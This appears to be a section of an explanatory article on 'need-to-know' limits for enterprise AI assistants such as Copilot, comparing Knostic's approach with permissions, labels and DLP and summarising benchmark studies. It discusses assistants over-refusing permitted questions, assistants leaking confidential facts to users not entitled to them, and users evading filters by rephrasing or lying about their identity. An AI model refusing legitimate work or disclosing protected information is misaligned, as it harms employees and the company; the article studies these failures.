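The notes for Yu's interviews outline the approach. The Resilient Cyber notes list visibility, policy enforcement and remediation, and the Security You Should Know notes add knowledge segmentation and continuous assessment. Most of the detail on how it works comes from Knostic's product pages and Milovanovic's post on the company's blog.

The company first defines its topics, such as pay, legal disputes or acquisitions, and its roles, which can be as broad as "someone in Sales". It then decides which roles need to know about which topics. Milovanovic separates this decision from enforcement and gives examples of questions a company must settle, such as whether a marketing intern should know next quarter's earnings targets.

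Next, the company questions the assistant as different users. According to Knostic's *Root out knowledge oversharing*, the software copies employees' roles and permissions and sends the assistant hundreds of prompts, such as a request to summarise sensitive contracts with a supplier. It traces each answer to the chat channel, folder or document library it came from.

The company then compares the answers with its policy. The assistant is oversharing if it gives the intern's profile names from a list of layoffs, and undersharing if it doesn't give a sales profile a delivery date that the policy allows. The notes to Security You Should Know mention both, but Knostic's product page describes only the search for oversharing.

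Finally, the company fixes the problems it has found. It can correct a permission, change a label or ask a file's owner to review who has access. It can also leave the file alone and limit the AI's answer depending on who asks. Knostic's *Real-Time Knowledge Controls* gives this example: "Finance sees numbers, interns see abstracts".

Limiting the answer is the most distinctive part of Yu's proposal, but it is the part Knostic documents least. The steps on that product page mostly classify content and adjust access before anyone asks a question. Knostic's *What We Do* says the company offers its rules for each user and topic to "AI firewalls", filters that check what passes between users and an LLM, but it doesn't explain how such a filter decides that an answer breaks a rule.

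SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Oversharing* advertises a webinar in which Yu was to show companies how to repeat the assessment continuously after the first round of fixes. Knostic also says it checks past Copilot conversations for gaps in the policy.

### Undersharing and the cost of refusals

Employees sometimes call a security team the "department of no" because it turns down so many requests. CISO Tradecraft's *How To Make Your AI Less Chatty (with Sounil Yu)* urges companies to become the "department of know" instead. The same pun appears in the SANS notice and on Knostic's website.

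The pun sums up why Yu also treats undersharing as a failure. Companies buy assistants to get answers faster, and refusing reasonable questions defeats that purpose. Undersharing is also harder to notice than a leaked list of layoffs, because an employee who is refused an answer may assume the refusal was correct.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose employees ask the assistant 1,000 questions, 50 of which it should refuse. One filter catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 950. A stricter filter catches 98% but wrongly blocks 10%. The table compares both filters with two extremes.

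| Invented case | Leaks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 0 |
| Filter | 5 | 19 |
| Stricter filter | 1 | 95 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 950 |

The first filter wrongly refuses only 2% of reasonable questions, but 19 of its 64 refusals are mistakes because reasonable questions far outnumber improper ones. The stricter filter prevents four more leaks but adds 76 needless refusals. That might be worthwhile for leaks about an acquisition, but not for leaks about the agenda of a routine meeting. A company can only make that choice if it counts both leaks and needless refusals.

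An assistant can also give a vaguer answer instead of refusing. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) calls this graduated disclosure. In one of its examples, an intern learns that the company was profitable but not that its revenue was $42.5 million.

### Comparison with permissions, labels and data loss prevention

Besides file permissions, companies commonly use sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP). Sensitivity labels can trigger encryption or limits on sharing. DLP blocks or reports files and messages that match set patterns.

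The table applies each control to two earlier examples: the intern who finds the list of layoffs, and the accounts clerk whose assistant infers a merger from files she needs.

| Control | What it checks | The intern's list | The clerk's merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Who may open the file | Stops the leak once someone corrects the setting | No effect, unless she loses files she needs |
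| Sensitivity labels | The category of the file | Stops the leak if the label is right and limits access | No effect, because the files are ordinary |
| DLP | Patterns and labels | Works only if the list matches a rule | Unlikely to recognise the inference |
| Need-to-know limits on answers | The subject of the answer and the user's role | Stops the leak if the filter recognises the subject | Could stop it on the same condition |

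Microsoft accepts Yu's need-to-know principle but applies it to files through established controls, whereas Yu would apply it to answers. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* tells site owners to tighten permissions, correct labels and remove old access. They must repeat this work because new files, group members and sharing links bring oversharing back. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* advises companies to train employees to label files, check the labels with DLP, and share highly confidential items only on a need-to-know basis.

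Knostic tells customers to keep Purview, Microsoft's product for labelling and data loss prevention (DLP), and advertises its own product on Microsoft's marketplace as a way to fine-tune such tools. Knostic says Purview mainly matches fixed patterns, so it misses subjects such as pay and legal disputes and flags harmless files. This understates what Purview can do, because it also has classifiers that learn a category from sample documents. Knostic's *Safely Unlock Hidden Copilot Knowledge in Microsoft 365* adds that restricting search and tuning DLP by hand takes administrators weeks. A need-to-know policy also takes work, but much of it falls to the managers who know what each job involves.

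Writers disagree more sharply about how much an assistant should be able to read. Milovanovic writes that companies can trust AI with "full data access" if they put smart controls on its output. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, reject relying on such filters, which they say give only probabilistic protection. They add that DLP can't detect whether an answer came from material the user may not open.

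Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft want a strict permission check before anything reaches the LLM. The assistant could use a file only if everyone in the exchange is allowed to open it. If Alice asked it to draft a reply to Bob, it couldn't use files that Bob can't open, even if Alice can.

Their rule is safer than a filter for files that an employee has no reason to see, provided the permissions are right. It can't help with the clerk, who is allowed to open all three files. A company could therefore use strict permissions to protect the files and answer limits to protect the conclusions, but it would be rash to loosen the permissions because it had bought a filter. Microsoft already sells a version of their approach in Copilot Tuning.

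### Research on access control for LLMs

*Contextual Candour* and other recent studies tested how well LLMs follow access rules, using systems other than Knostic's. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes three approaches: putting the rules in the LLM's instructions, adding a separate permission check, and training the LLM to follow the rules.

In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested how well LLMs follow instructions that restrict access to data. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and put three sets of 3,500 questions to seven LLMs. Users could see their own records, and only supervisors and the personnel department could see anyone else's. Grok-2, the best model overall, handled 96% of permitted requests correctly but only 65% of forbidden ones. GPT-4o answered 59% of supervisors' requests correctly, although supervisors were always entitled to an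 answer.

*PrivacyBench* (2025) tested somewhat newer models as personal assistants. Retrieval returned documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, and assistants with no special privacy instructions revealed secrets in 15.8% of conversations. GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.6% when asked directly. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, but the spread suggests that a company should test the model it uses.

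To test the separate check, *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used Dungeons & Dragons spells in place of company files and character types in place of jobs. Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and allowed 128. The best LLM filter caught 91% of the forbidden questions, and 87% of the questions it blocked were forbidden. Those figures imply that it also blocked about 28% of the permitted questions.

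At the same rates, the 1,000 invented questions above would produce about five leaks and more than 260 needless refusals, compared with 19 needless refusals for the invented filter. The comparison is rough, because questions about spells differ from office questions and the models were small enough to run on a company's own machines. Still, it shows that a buyer learns little from a filter's catch rate alone. A conventional filter that matched exact tags caught 98% of the forbidden questions, but it also refused about a quarter of the permitted ones.

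Srivastav and colleagues tried all three approaches. They invented company records with eight sensitivity levels, and four user roles from intern to executive. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that suit the user's role and penalise leaks, including paraphrased ones. The table gives their results for one model, Qwen-2.5-14B. An answer counts as a leak if it reveals at least one fact above the user's level, and as correct if it is consistent with the records or rightly refuses.

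| Method | Answers that leaked | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 47% | 90% |
| Separate allow-or-refuse check | 61% | 95% |
| Training on sample answers | 56% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6% | 96% |

The separate check did badly because it could only allow or refuse a question. Once it allowed one, the LLM could still include sensitive details in its answer. After reinforcement learning, two other models leaked in 15% and 17% of answers. On a set of clinical notes, the three models leaked in 10% to 38% of answers.

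Srivastav and colleagues also found that filtering finished answers still performed worse than their method. Yu's proposal may have the same weakness, since a firewall added to an existing assistant works in much the same way. They agree with him, though, that filtering the retrieved passages isn't enough.

### Objections to need-to-know control

Someone has to write the policy and keep it current. A company with 40 roles and 100 topics would have 4,000 decisions to make, and every reorganisation would change some of them. Knostic says customers can begin an assessment without defining topics or roles. They can start with one department, or even with a user who has no permissions, and Knostic supplies questions on subjects that companies often consider sensitive. The first results therefore reflect Knostic's idea of what is sensitive, and managers still have to decide who needs what information.

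Training the rules into the LLM would make upkeep even harder. Srivastav and colleagues assume that the policy stays fixed after training. They also tested only hierarchical roles, where each role can see everything that the role below it can. Finance and personnel departments don't fit into one such hierarchy, because each needs confidential information that the other doesn't. *Permit* (2026) describes a similar problem with many rule-based systems, whose overhead grows as a company adds roles, levels and subjects.

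A second doubt is whether software can judge what a person needs to know. The hosts of Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast raised a similar doubt with Yu. Milovanovic's split between decision and enforcement suggests that software doesn't have to make that judgement. People can decide in advance that accounts clerks don't need to know about mergers, for example, and the software then only has to recognise an answer about a merger. That task is easier, but the error rates above show that software still often gets it wrong.

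Fixed roles also don't account for temporary needs. If the finance director asks the clerk to prepare payments for the merger, the clerk needs the answer that the rule blocks. The "intent-aware access policies" promised in the SANS notice might allow for this, but the software would then have to infer why the clerk was asking, which is the kind of judgment that fixed rules were meant to avoid.

Users may also get around a filter by rephrasing a question or approaching the subject indirectly. Milovanovic reports that Yu suggests watching for people "dancing around" a subject over a series of questions. This could expose a persistent snoop, but an auditor with a legitimate task might ask much the same questions. Checking the answer also helps, because it contains the same secret however the question is worded. With their best model, Lorenzo and colleagues caught 60% of forbidden requests by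 checking only questions, 87% by checking only answers and 91% by checking both.

A check on answers must recognise more than exact words and numbers. After reinforcement learning, Srivastav and colleagues' Qwen model still leaked information from clinical notes, and 72% of the leaks were approximations, such as rounded figures. Users can also lie about who they are, and in tests by Fazlija and colleagues, no model responded correctly to such lies much more than half the time. An assistant should therefore take a user's identity from the company's login system, not from what the user claims in the chat.

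Yu and Knostic have done least to answer the objection that there are no independent tests. Knostic calls its own assessment "independent, objective", but it sells the remedy for the problems the assessment finds. It says the assessment uncovers 80% of the high-priority problems in less than 20% of the time, without explaining how it counted the problems it missed. It also promises to reduce false positives over time but gives no starting rate.

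A useful test would put each question to the assistant twice, once from someone entitled to the answer and once from someone who isn't. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants that store facts about their owners, shows why both versions are necessary. The assistants kept protected facts from the wrong people in 4,202 of 5,475 cases, but mostly because they had failed to store or find the fact, not because they had applied a permission. An assistant like that would do well in a test for leaks but wouldn't give employees the answers they need.
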